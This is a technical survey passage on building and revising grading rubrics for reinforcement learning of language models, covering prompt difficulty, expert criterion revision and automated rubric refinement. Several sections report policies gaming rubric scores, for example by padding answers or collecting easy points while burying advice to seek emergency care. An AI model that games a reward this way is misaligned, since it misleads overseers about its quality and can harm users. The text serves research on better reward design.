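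So a policy can improve a lot on hard prompts without training on them. This doesn't show that easier prompts are better, because Ye and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on hard prompts. The easier conversations also weren't close to saturation. OpenAI's scores for o3 on the full set and the hard subset imply that it averaged only about 67 out of 100 on the other 4,000 conversations, and Qwen3-32B was much weaker than o3.

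The responses also grew much longer during training, and Ye and colleagues found that they became less concise, clear and readable. The reported scores are not adjusted for length. Under the adjustment that OpenAI later adopted, an extra 2,000 characters would lower the score by about 16 points, roughly half of the gain from 0.147 to 0.446. Easier prompts evidently don't prevent a policy from gaming the score by adding material.

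Mehta and colleagues aimed for the useful band of difficulty by having experts look at leading models' responses while writing each rubric and adjust the difficulty task by task. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 of these prompts raised the share of criteria it met by 15.5 percentage points on similar prompts it hadn't seen. Its scores also rose by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 points on MultiChallenge. Both tests come from other sources but also consist of prompts chosen because models failed them, so the gains may not extend to ordinary requests.

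The comparison by Kim and colleagues can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because their harder prompts came with new criteria. More direct evidence would come from training one policy on a hard subset and another on a random sample of the same size, with expert-written rubrics for both, then testing both on unselected prompts. For now, the case for hard prompts in rubric-based training rests mainly on the mathematics results and on how GRPO works.

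### Ways to limit the skew

#### Mixing in ordinary prompts

Adding a random sample of ordinary prompts is the simplest remedy. If half the training set comes from the whole pool, every kind of prompt keeps at least half its normal share. In the *ClinConsensus* example, mixing the medium and high cases equally with a random sample would raise the share of patient education from 4.5% to about 9%.

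Many of the added prompts will have no effect at first, because the policy already answers them well, but they still protect against forgetting. If the policy begins to fail on one of them, its group will contain both good and bad responses, and GRPO will push the policy away from the bad ones. This protects only the qualities that the rubric covers, and the extra sampling takes compute.

*V-Rubrics* (2026) trains models to answer questions about images, using a fixed mixture of difficulty levels. A model first attempted each question eight times. Of the 50,248 questions in the final set, 36.1% had no successes, 50.4% had one to five and 13.6% had six or seven. The set excludes questions with eight successes, which would best reveal forgetting.

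#### Quotas by topic

Quotas fix each topic's share of the set, and prompts are then selected by difficulty within each topic. They work well when the developer knows which topics matter to users. For patient education to keep its 13.8% share in a selection of 800 cases from *ClinConsensus*, the set would need about 111 such cases. The medium and high groups contain only 72 between them, so at least 39 would have to come from the low group. Maintaining coverage with a quota can therefore mean including some easier prompts. A quota can also use up the hard prompts on a topic quickly, and experts would then need to write more.

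Quotas don't correct for differences that nobody has labelled, such as how long a conversation is or whether the user is upset. A random sample covers these automatically, so quotas work best when randomly sampled prompts are mixed in.

#### Reweighting

Weighting prompts by topic instead of difficulty can achieve the same shares without changing which prompts are in the set, and it keeps the emphasis on hard prompts within each topic. With the 1,600 medium and high cases, each patient education case would need a weight of about 3.1 and every other case about 0.9. The effective sample would still be 83% of the full size, but 72 cases would have the influence of 221, so the policy might learn their peculiarities. Weighting also cannot restore a topic that selection has removed entirely.

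Developers can also use weights to favour prompts in the useful band. *DARE* (2026) predicts each prompt's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, updates the predictions as the policy changes, and draws middling prompts more often. At one setting of its formula, the chance of drawing a prompt is proportional to d × (1 − d), where d is the predicted difficulty. A prompt with a difficulty of 0.5 is then drawn 2.8 times as often as one at 0.1 or 0.9. This makes training more efficient, but it adds a skew towards middling prompts rather than correcting an existing skew.

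#### Refreshing the selection

A hard subset becomes outdated as the policy improves. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) re-estimated difficulty throughout GRPO training on GSM8K and trained only on problems within a chosen difficulty band. Keeping the band at medium difficulty gave 64.5% test accuracy. Moving to a moderately harder band as the model improved gave 65.9%, but going one band further reduced accuracy to 64.1%. These are averages of three runs, and the differences are small. The results fit the view that the best training prompts are somewhat hard for the current policy.

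Difficulty estimates are also noisy. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly listed the problems that a small model solved at most 10% of the time. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of problems in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.63 with 8 responses per problem and 0.73 with 16. Two lists of equal length would then share about 77% and 84% of their problems, respectively. They project that an overlap of 0.90 would take about 242 responses per problem.

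Discarding a prompt permanently after a few failures is therefore risky. An earlier procedure had set aside 218 problems because the model earned no reward on them in at least one training run, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts. Chakma and colleagues also found that the model did improve on supposedly unlearnable problems, at roughly a third of the rate for learnable ones. Repeating the selection gives such prompts another chance. The responses GRPO already collects can supply the estimates for prompts in training, but the developer must sample extra responses to get estimates for the prompts left out.

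#### Helping the policy with hard prompts

Another approach keeps very hard prompts and makes success on them more likely. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, show part of the rubric to the policy while it writes. Early in training, the policy sees nearly all of the criteria for one response in each group, progressively fewer for the others, and none for the last. They show fewer criteria as training continues. The policy learns from these responses as if it had written them without help, so that it can eventually meet the criteria on its own.

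*RISE-RL* (2026) gives more selective hints. The policy first answers without help, and the criteria are then ranked by their points multiplied by the number of responses that failed them. An 8-point criterion that three responses failed (24) ranks above a 5-point criterion that four failed (20). Up to five of the top-ranked criteria are added as a hint at the end of the user's message. For problems with checkable answers, *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reformulates those the model can't solve and adjusts their difficulty to its progress. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods.

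These methods counteract GRPO's tendency to ignore the hardest prompts, but they don't restore topics that selection has removed. Hints from a flawed rubric would also help the policy meet its flawed criteria, so experts need to check the rubrics first.

With any of these remedies, a developer needs a test set of randomly chosen prompts to see how the policy performs in normal use. Zhou and colleagues tested on 500 conversations drawn at random from HealthBench, which avoids selecting for difficulty, although HealthBench's prompts may not match what people ask. The developer should also break down the scores by topic, because a gain in neurology can hide a loss in patient education.

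## Experts revising criteria after reading model answers

Experts can also restore headroom by keeping the prompts and rewriting the criteria after reading some model answers. This leaves the mix of topics unchanged and fixes omissions that are hard to avoid in a first draft.

An expert who writes a rubric before seeing any answers lists what she would say herself and the mistakes she has seen people make. She is likely to leave out requirements that seem too obvious to state and mistakes that language models make but people rarely do. She also can't tell which of her criteria every model will meet.

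### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way people's criteria change as they grade answers. In the study, nine practitioners who build products with language models used a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's output. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had listed the well-known people and things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad and could edit the criteria that the tool suggested.

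Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out many of their criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them had required every item on a list to be a proper noun, but after reading more lists they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant, unsure whether the model could turn the hashtag "#Nike" into "Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

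The proper-noun example shows that reading answers can lower a standard as well as raise it. An expert who reads mostly weak answers may come to accept their common faults, and the rubric will then saturate sooner. To restore headroom, she needs to read answers at least as good as the best the policy now produces.

An expert who changes a criterion needs to regrade earlier responses. In a study by Shankar and colleagues, one participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. The researchers compare criteria drift to how teachers update a marking scheme as they read more students' work, and they doubt that criteria would ever settle completely. The study was small, and its participants were not specialists grading answers in their own field. It shows that people change their criteria, but it didn't test whether the new criteria were better.

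### Four ways to revise a rubric

Criterion revision means adding, splitting, tightening or removing criteria after reading responses. The table gives an example of each for a patient with athlete's foot. The example of splitting comes from *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of online medical consultations. The other three are invented.

| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
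| Adding | No criterion about diabetes | Asks whether the patient has diabetes, which makes foot infections more dangerous |
| Splitting | States how long to continue treatment and gives daily-care advice (8 points) | States how long to continue treatment (5 points); gives daily-care advice (3 points) |
| Tightening | Says when to see a doctor | Says to seek prompt care if redness spreads or a fever develops |
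| Removing | Recommends the cream that the original doctor chose | No criterion, because other creams work as well |

Adding or tightening a criterion creates a spread in scores if some of the policy's responses meet the new version and others don't. A new criterion shouldn't overlap with an old one.

Dixit and Hosseini found that splitting a criterion can raise or lower a score. In the athlete's foot example, the effect depends on the grader. Before the split, a response that says how long to continue treatment but gives no daily-care advice should earn 0 of 8 points, because the MedRealMM grader's instructions require a response to meet every part of a criterion. A grader that wrongly credits partial success would give it all 8, the error Zhou and colleagues wanted the split to prevent. After the split, the response earns 5 points.

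Removing a criterion that every response meets lowers the scores without separating the responses any better. Suppose two responses earn 95 and 90 of 100 points, and an expert removes criteria worth 50 points that both responses meet. Their scores fall from 95% and 90% to 90% and 80%. The benchmark now appears to have more headroom, but the GRPO advantages are unchanged. Such a criterion is often worth keeping, especially if it concerns safety, because it will show if the policy later loses the behaviour. Removal makes more sense for criteria that are wrong or irrelevant.

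### Reading several answers before writing

Experts can also read answers before they write any criteria. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, used this approach for Hyperscribe, an assistant built into an electronic health record (EHR). Hyperscribe listens to a medical visit and writes notes and other updates to the patient's chart. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, most of them excerpts from real visits, in the following steps:

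1. A clinician reads the transcript and the patient's history.
2. She compares three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe and marks the best and the worst.
3. She writes weighted criteria, either from scratch or by editing a draft.
4. A language model scores the best and worst notes three times each. The rubric passes only if the best note's lowest score is above the worst note's highest score.
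5. A second clinician repeats the process independently.

Clinicians reported spending a median of 18 minutes per case, with a range of 5 to 30 minutes. The project took 919 hours, including training, over five months. A little over half of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians created passed the test, which suggests that they often needed more than one attempt. The final benchmark used 1,646 rubrics, two per case.

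The clinicians found some kinds of clinical reasoning hard to put into criteria. Treatment plans, including medication changes, follow-up visits and orders for scans, were a common problem. One clinician said the rubrics tended to be too generic for these decisions. Others struggled to write criteria that captured a patient's emotions, or that separated a patient's history from an anecdote the clinician had told about herself.

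The best notes scored a median of 83 percentage points higher than the worst, but this gap is weak evidence of how well the rubrics rank other notes, because the acceptance test had already removed rubrics that didn't separate the two. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, compared how two clinicians' rubrics for the same case ranked ten new notes. The rankings agreed only moderately, even though each rubric had passed its own acceptance test. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the median Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.47 to 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

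The test can also encourage clinicians to write criteria that don't matter. When the best and worst notes were about equally good, one clinician felt she was looking for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring system.

### Repeated rounds of physician feedback

MedRealMM contains 5,620 consultations from JD Health, a Chinese online healthcare platform where patients can upload photographs. Claude Opus 4.7 drafts a rubric for each case from the consultation and the original doctor's reply. Physicians then point out missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked dangers, and the model rewrites the rubric. This repeats until the physicians have no further changes, which took three rounds. The finished rubrics have 3 to 19 criteria each.

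The physicians review draft criteria instead of comparing several model answers. They can catch medical errors and remove criteria that fit only the original doctor's reply, but they are less likely to notice what a stronger answer would add or which criteria every model already meets. The rubric may still be incomplete after a round with no changes, which shows only that the reviewers have no more objections.

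The finished rubrics left plenty of headroom, with the best models scoring around 50 out of 100. Some of that headroom may come from model graders being stricter than physicians. When physicians applied the rubrics to Claude Opus 4.7's responses in 200 cases, their scores averaged 59.5, while the averages from three model graders ranged from 49.3 to 52.7.

Experts can also use disagreement between graders to decide which criteria to re-examine. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a process in which a second clinician first checks each rubric for missing criteria and poor weights (physicians also reviewed the rubrics in HealthBench Professional). Three models and a clinician then grade the responses. If at least two models disagree with the clinician on a criterion, she reconsiders her verdict. She could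 also use these disagreements to find unclear wording, though the study covers only five tasks.

### Revision in response to high scores

Experts working on *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revised rubrics because a model scored too well. DRACO is a benchmark of 100 research tasks adapted from requests to Perplexity, an AI search company. Its 26 rubric writers included doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. An expert took 45 to 60 minutes to draft a rubric with a language model's help, and a second expert suggested changes. Perplexity's research system then attempted the task. If it scored above 90%, the first expert revised the work and the process began again.

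About 45% of tasks went back for revision at this stage. The finished rubrics average 39 criteria, and the best system scored 70.5%. But Zhong and colleagues don't report scores on the unrevised rubrics, so it's unclear how much of this headroom the revisions created. Neither the Hyperscribe papers nor MedRealMM compares scores before and after revision.

A score above 90% may mean that the rubric is too lenient or the task is too easy. In either case, DRACO sends the task back to the same expert, although adding criteria won't help if the task is too easy.

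As with adversarial prompts, some rubrics may also pass the test by luck. The average score over DRACO's 100 tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points between grading runs. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for a single task is about 0.3 × √100 = 3 points. A task with a true average of 92% would score 90% or less, and so pass, about a quarter of the time. With up to three attempts, it would have a 58% chance of passing even if the expert changed nothing.

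### Learning from strong answers without copying them

#### A correct point the expert didn't know

Suppose the patient with athlete's foot takes the antidepressant nortriptyline. A strong answer warns that terbinafine tablets, an antifungal treatment, can raise nortriptyline levels in the blood. The expert didn't know this, so she should check it in a drug reference, because a convincing answer may be wrong, and then decide whether it matters for this patient.

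If it does, she still has to word the criterion carefully. A criterion that rewards any mention of the interaction would disadvantage responses that recommend terbinafine cream, even though very little of the cream enters the blood. It would be fairer to deduct points from responses that recommend the tablets without warning about the interaction. A second expert who hasn't read the strong answer can check whether the new criterion would penalise other good responses.

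#### A standard higher than users need

People may also raise their standards without noticing. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. Among 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that hadn't changed, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

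Individual voters became harsher over time, so new voters can't explain the whole increase. Accounting for the prompts' language, content and difficulty hardly changed the result. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. These voters were members of the public, but experts who regularly read strong answers may similarly become more demanding.

A higher standard can be useful if the answers that meet it help users more. Requiring the name of the fungus doesn't help a patient who only wants to know which cream to buy. Before adding a criterion, the expert can ask what the user would miss or do differently if a response didn't meet it. If nothing would change for the user, it's better to let the rubric saturate and find a harder prompt.

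#### A model's style as a requirement

Strong responses often come from a few models with recognizable habits, and experts can mistake these habits for quality. In the Hyperscribe project, clinicians didn't know which company's model had written each note. Among the notes they marked as best or worst, they marked 72.1% of those from Anthropic's models as best, compared with 56.8% of those from OpenAI's. Anthropic's notes may have been better, but a clinician who writes criteria to separate the best note from the worst could also end up rewarding one developer's headings, length or phrasing.

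A policy can copy such features without giving better advice. Experts can reduce this risk by reading strong answers from people and from several developers' models, and by writing criteria that describe what the user needs instead of how the best answer looked. They can still include criteria about style. For example, MedRealMM includes length limits in its rubrics because JD Health limits the length of doctors' messages.

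### Comparing scores across versions

Revising a rubric makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Suppose policy A scored 0.95 on the first version of a rubric, and a later policy, B, scores 0.80 on the second. B may still be better. If the developer has kept A's responses, the same grader can score them on the second version. If A now scores 0.65, B is ahead by 0.15.

Scores can differ widely between versions of the criteria. In *DRACO* (2026), a training method unrelated to Perplexity's benchmark of the same name, policies averaged 67% or 74%, depending on the setup, on criteria that models revised during training. The full method's responses scored 91.3% on a fixed set of rubrics.

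To make regrading possible, developers should number each rubric version, keep old versions and responses, and report which version and grader produced each score. Regrading can still be unfair to model A if experts revised the rubric after reading only A's responses, because the new criteria will target A's weaknesses. The same bias arises when a model's own scores determine a hard subset. Using other models' responses to guide the revision reduces this bias.

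Developers can also leave a set of prompts and rubrics unchanged and report scores on it separately. Shah and colleagues used the same rubrics for seven versions of Hyperscribe, so the scores are directly comparable. The median rose from 84% to about 95%, but in each of the last three versions, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. Agreement between two clinicians' rubrics also fell, to a median tau of 0.38 to 0.43, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the ceiling on scores, since notes of similar quality are harder to rank. A fixed set therefore needs new items before the old ones saturate, and at least one model should answer both the old and new items to connect the two sets of scores.

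Having experts rate the same answer twice can show whether their standards have changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. In both rounds, each researcher rated the same human-written idea along with AI-generated ideas. Zhang and colleagues used the first-round ratings to choose AI ideas for the second round that the researchers should like more. The AI ideas' average rating rose by 0.29 points out of 10, but the repeated idea's rating rose by 0.44. Subtracting each researcher's change on the repeated idea left no improvement in the AI ideas' ratings.

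The rise for the unchanged idea could have been due to chance, so a correction based on a single repeated item is noisy. With many items, the correction can work well. On Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues estimated the change in voters' standards from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracted it from each model's results. This reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. Experts who revise rubrics could do the same by regrading a batch of old answers in each round, without knowing which answers they had seen before.

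## Sharpening rubrics by comparing strong responses before training

Experts who revise rubrics after reading model answers work too slowly to cover the tens of thousands of prompts in a typical training set. A language model can make similar revisions much faster. It compares strong responses to a prompt and writes their differences into the rubric before training begins. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops a method of this kind and argues mathematically for using the strongest responses available, because a rubric's mistakes about the best responses do far more harm in training than its mistakes about poor ones.

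### Why mistakes about the best responses matter most

Reinforcement learning often has two aims. It raises the policy's average score, and it keeps the policy close to the original model. A number called β sets how much staying close matters. The policy that balances the two aims best gives each response this probability:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score ÷ β)

If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.2, training multiplies the probability of a response that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0, by e⁵ ≈ 148. A smaller β makes training favour high scores more strongly.

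The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. The true quality of the original model's responses to a prompt spreads evenly between 0 and 1. Defining quality by rank guarantees this, so that a response of quality 0.9 is better than 90% of the original model's responses.
2. The rubric's scores also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rubric can put responses in the wrong order, but it doesn't give many of them the same score.
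3. A response's score depends only on its quality, so equally good responses score the same.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 in *Chasing the Tail* has two parts. The rubric's mistakes don't affect how far the policy moves from the original model, which depends only on β. (The usual measure of this distance, the KL divergence, is 0.65 when β is 0.2.) The mistakes do affect how good the policy becomes:

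mean quality = ∫₀¹ q(s) e^(s/β) ds ÷ [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Here q(s) is the true quality of responses that score s, and a perfect rubric has q(s) = s. The exponential term gives high scores much more weight. With β at 0.2, the highest-scoring tenth of responses carries

(e⁵ − e^4.5) ÷ (e⁵ − 1) ≈ 40%

of the weight, and the lowest-scoring tenth carries about 0.4%. A mistake at the top therefore costs about 90 times as much as the same mistake at the bottom.

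The table applies the theorem to rubrics that rank one group of responses in exact reverse order and the rest correctly. The original model's mean quality is 0.5.

| Group in reverse order | Mean quality, β = 0.2 | Mean quality, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.807 | 0.980 |
| Bottom half | 0.792 | 0.980 |
| Top half | 0.632 | 0.520 |
| Bottom tenth | 0.807 | 0.980 |
| Top tenth | 0.804 | 0.919 |

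Reversing the top half does much more damage than reversing the bottom half. It also leads to over-optimization, in which training harder against a flawed score makes responses worse. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.02 reduces mean quality from 0.632 to 0.520.

Reversing the order of only the top tenth of responses lowers mean quality surprisingly little, even though that tenth carries so much weight, because all of these responses are good. Even as β approaches zero, mean quality settles at 0.9. The theorem is therefore a better argument for ranking a broad group of good responses correctly than for perfecting the order of the very best. The calculations by Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion, since ranking the top 40% correctly is enough for nearly optimal results even if the rubric misranks the rest.

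The third assumption is the least realistic. A rubric that rewards padding gives a higher score to the longer of two equally good responses, and the theorem doesn't cover this kind of mistake.

### When the best responses tie

A saturated rubric violates the second assumption because it gives many good responses the same score. Zhang and colleagues note that a rubric can easily give excellent and merely great responses equal scores, but their theorem covers only rubrics that rank responses wrongly.

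Suppose a rubric ranks the bottom 60% of responses correctly and gives full marks to the top 40%. The tied responses range in quality from 0.6 to 1, with a mean of 0.8. Training can move the policy towards this group, but it can't favour the better responses within it. Mean quality therefore can't rise above 0.8, however small β is. Mean quality could approach 1 if the rubric ranked every response correctly.

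A policy that writes only responses from the tied group has a KL divergence of ln(1 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.92 from the original model. At that divergence, a rubric without ties would give a mean quality of about 0.85. So ties lower mean quality even before the policy reaches the ceiling.

New criteria help only if they rank the tied responses correctly, in which case mean quality can again approach 1. If they rank the responses at random, mean quality stays at 0.8, even though the scores now vary and give GRPO a training signal. If they reverse the correct order, mean quality can fall to 0.6, which is worse than with the saturated rubric.

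### Refinement through differentiation

Zhang and colleagues call their method refinement-through-differentiation. A language model first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The rubric then goes through several rounds of revision:

1. A grader scores a pool of strong responses with the current rubric.
2. The two highest-scoring responses become the comparison pair.
3. The rubric-writing model reads the prompt, the rubric and the pair, and revises the rubric to separate them. It can add, rewrite, split or delete criteria.
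4. The grader rescores the pool with the new rubric, and the next round compares the new top two.

The instructions advise writing criteria so that a response fails about half of them, which keeps its score well below the maximum. They don't identify the better response, so the model has to decide which differences make a response better.

In one example, a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye now has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc, and the task is to give the likely diagnosis. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro both identified a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each earned 18 of 20 points on the original rubric. On the revised rubric, one earned 25 of 27 points and the other 22.

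Two new criteria gave the two responses different scores. One awarded 2 points for saying that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis, and the other awarded 1 point for noting that the clot may affect other nerves. The imaging criterion rewards something a doctor would want to know. But the prompt asked only for a diagnosis, and the lower-scoring response explained more fully how the infection had spread from the tear duct, so a physician might prefer it.

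The comparison needs responses from stronger models because the policy rarely writes excellent ones. A developer could instead use strong responses to train a conventional reward model, which learns to predict which of two responses a judge prefers. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on medical prompts, training the reward model on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses instead of the policy's own lowered the trained policy's HealthBench score from 0.304 to 0.280. They suspect that such a reward model learns superficial features of the stronger model's writing. A rubric should be less vulnerable to this because each criterion has to name something specific.

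### Results in health and finance

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts and, separately, on 1,147 finance prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote and revised the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the responses during training. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished model that Qwen's developers built from the same base.

The "great" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "good" ones came from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The "diverse" pairs used 16 responses per prompt, drawn from a list of 16 leading models. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy, along with scores on HealthBench and the finance part of PRBench.

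| Training | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% | 0.174 |
| Imitating great responses | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% | 0.222 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Revised with 1 good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Revised with 1 great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Revised with 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
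| Revised with 4 great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

Comparing one good pair with one great pair best isolates the effect of response quality, because GPT-4.1 revised each rubric once. Great responses led to better results on all four measures. Using four pairs instead of one helped further, though this also gave GPT-4.1 more chances to improve the rubric. Diversity mattered less, adding 3 points to the win rate in health and under 1 point in finance.

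On medical prompts, reinforcement learning with the initial rubrics achieved a lower win rate than training the policy to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the revised rubrics made reinforcement learning clearly better than imitation. The gains were smaller on general prompts from LMArena, where the win rate rose from 29.7% with the initial rubrics to 35.1% after revision with four great and diverse pairs.

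#### Accuracy among strong responses

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preferences between two responses to the same prompt. The test used 1,000 prompts, with high-reward pairs from Qwen3-8B and low-reward pairs from the untrained base model.

| Rubric | High-reward accuracy | Low-reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
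| 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The revisions improved accuracy most among the stronger responses, as expected from the theory. But diverse pairs led to slightly lower high-reward accuracy than the other four great pairs, even though they produced the better policy. The 1.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

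All the high-reward figures are below 50% because ties count as wrong. If the initial rubrics tied on 35% of pairs and chose correctly on 62% of the others, their accuracy would be 0.65 × 0.62 ≈ 40%. Reducing the ties to 21% would raise accuracy to 49%, even if the rubrics still chose correctly on only 62% of the untied pairs. Breaking ties at random would also raise accuracy, because half the guesses would be right. The accuracy test therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from better judgment.

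The scores of the trained policies are stronger evidence, because random tie-breaking gives a policy no reason to improve.

#### Over-optimization came later

In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, improved early, but then their win rates and benchmark scores fell rapidly. Policies trained on rubrics revised repeatedly with diverse pairs kept their gains for much longer but eventually declined too. Better rubrics delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it, so a developer still has to decide when to stop training.

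Strong and weaker pairs also led to somewhat different revisions. GPT-4.1 described the changes to the medical rubrics, and Zhang and colleagues sorted them into groups. Great pairs accounted for 55.9% of the revisions that split a complex criterion and 58.9% of those that clarified a criterion's scope. Good pairs accounted for 56.5% of new penalties and 67.2% of error corrections. Weaker responses contain more plain mistakes, which may explain the extra penalties. Most of these differences are modest, though, and error corrections made up only 0.9% of all revisions.

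#### One model as writer and judge

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final responses, so that disagreement between the writer and the judge couldn't obscure the effect of the revisions. But this means the win rates measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences, including any that people don't share.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that models can grade their own responses too generously even when using HealthBench's rubrics. That finding doesn't apply directly here because GPT-4.1 judged another model's responses, but GPT-4.1 might still favour responses that reflect its own priorities.

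HealthBench and PRBench provide a partial check by standards that GPT-4.1 didn't set, because physicians and finance professionals wrote their criteria. Policies trained with the best revised rubrics scored 0.051 higher on HealthBench and 0.033 higher on PRBench than those trained with the initial rubrics. The check is useful because win rates and benchmark scores can disagree, as when revising with one good pair raised the health win rate slightly but lowered the HealthBench score.

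Neither benchmark shows whether the responses were better overall, because a policy can gain rubric points while judges who don't see the rubric rate its answers lower. Mahmoud and colleagues found this in their experiments.

### Difficulty evolution in RubricHub

*RubricHub*, a collection of about 110,000 prompts with model-written rubrics, creates its rubrics in three steps. First, a model writes criteria using a reference response and general rules. Next, a model merges criteria written by several different models, which should reduce the influence of any one model's blind spots. The last step, difficulty evolution, compares strong responses and adds harder criteria.

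A model compares two responses that scored highly under the earlier criteria and looks for differences that the merged rubric misses. It then writes stricter criteria, ideally ones that only the better response meets. The final rubric is the merged rubric plus these new criteria, so criteria that every response meets stay in it.

The finished rubrics have plenty of headroom. Medical and writing prompts have more than 30 criteria on average, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than those in the training experiments, averages only about 0.6. Flawed criteria could partly explain that low score.

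The ablation, which tests a method by adding or removing its parts, used Qwen3-14B-Base and two medical benchmarks. Each row adds one step to the row above.

| Rubric construction | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the rubric directly | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With reference response and rules | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With criteria from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With difficulty evolution | 66.2 | 79.5 |

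Difficulty evolution added 1.2 points on HealthBench, less than the first improvement, which only gave the rubric writer a reference response and better instructions. It added 3.9 points on LLMEval-Med. In a separate test of penalties, *RubricHub* reports 75.3 on LLMEval-Med for what appears to be the same training setup, 4.2 points below the figure in the table. This discrepancy is larger than the 3.9-point gain, which makes the gain hard to trust.

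The evidence for the whole procedure is stronger than the evidence for its last step alone. Replacing the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts with ones from the RubricHub procedure raised the trained model's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. The prompts were the same, so the rubrics must explain the gain.

*RubricHub* uses only criteria that award points. Adding penalties lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, probably because graders often misjudge them. Omitting penalties avoids these errors, but then nothing in the rubric discourages needless or harmful advice.

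*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the response makes the right decision for the user. The trained policy wrote answers four times as long and sometimes buried the advice to seek emergency care.

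In these experiments, the rubric added up the points for each criterion, so a policy could make up for a missed decision with easier points elsewhere. When the same criteria earned points only in groups that a response had to satisfy completely, the policy recovered about a third of the loss. The wording of the criteria was not the main cause of the loss. A longer, harder rubric gives a policy more chances to offset missed decisions with easier points, unless the most important criteria carry enough weight or count as requirements.

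### Splitting criteria recursively

Another approach is to find criteria that too many strong responses meet and break them into smaller ones. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call their version recursive rubric decomposition (RRD) in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. A model first reads eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes an initial rubric.

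If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model proposes two finer criteria to replace it. Filters reject a new criterion if a response from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, meets it while a response from GPT-4o doesn't, or if it conflicts with or largely repeats an existing criterion. The process continues with the new criteria and stops after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of responses, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

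#### Why more criteria don't always help

Shen and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that a rubric prefers the wrong response. In the simplest case, all criteria are equally informative and every pair of them has the same correlation, ρ. The limit then falls as the following quantity rises:

effective number of criteria = m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the actual number. If the correlation is 0.2, then 7 criteria are worth about 3.2 independent ones and 20 are worth about 4.2. No number of criteria could be worth more than 5. Splitting one criterion into two closely related ones therefore adds much less information than the longer rubric suggests.

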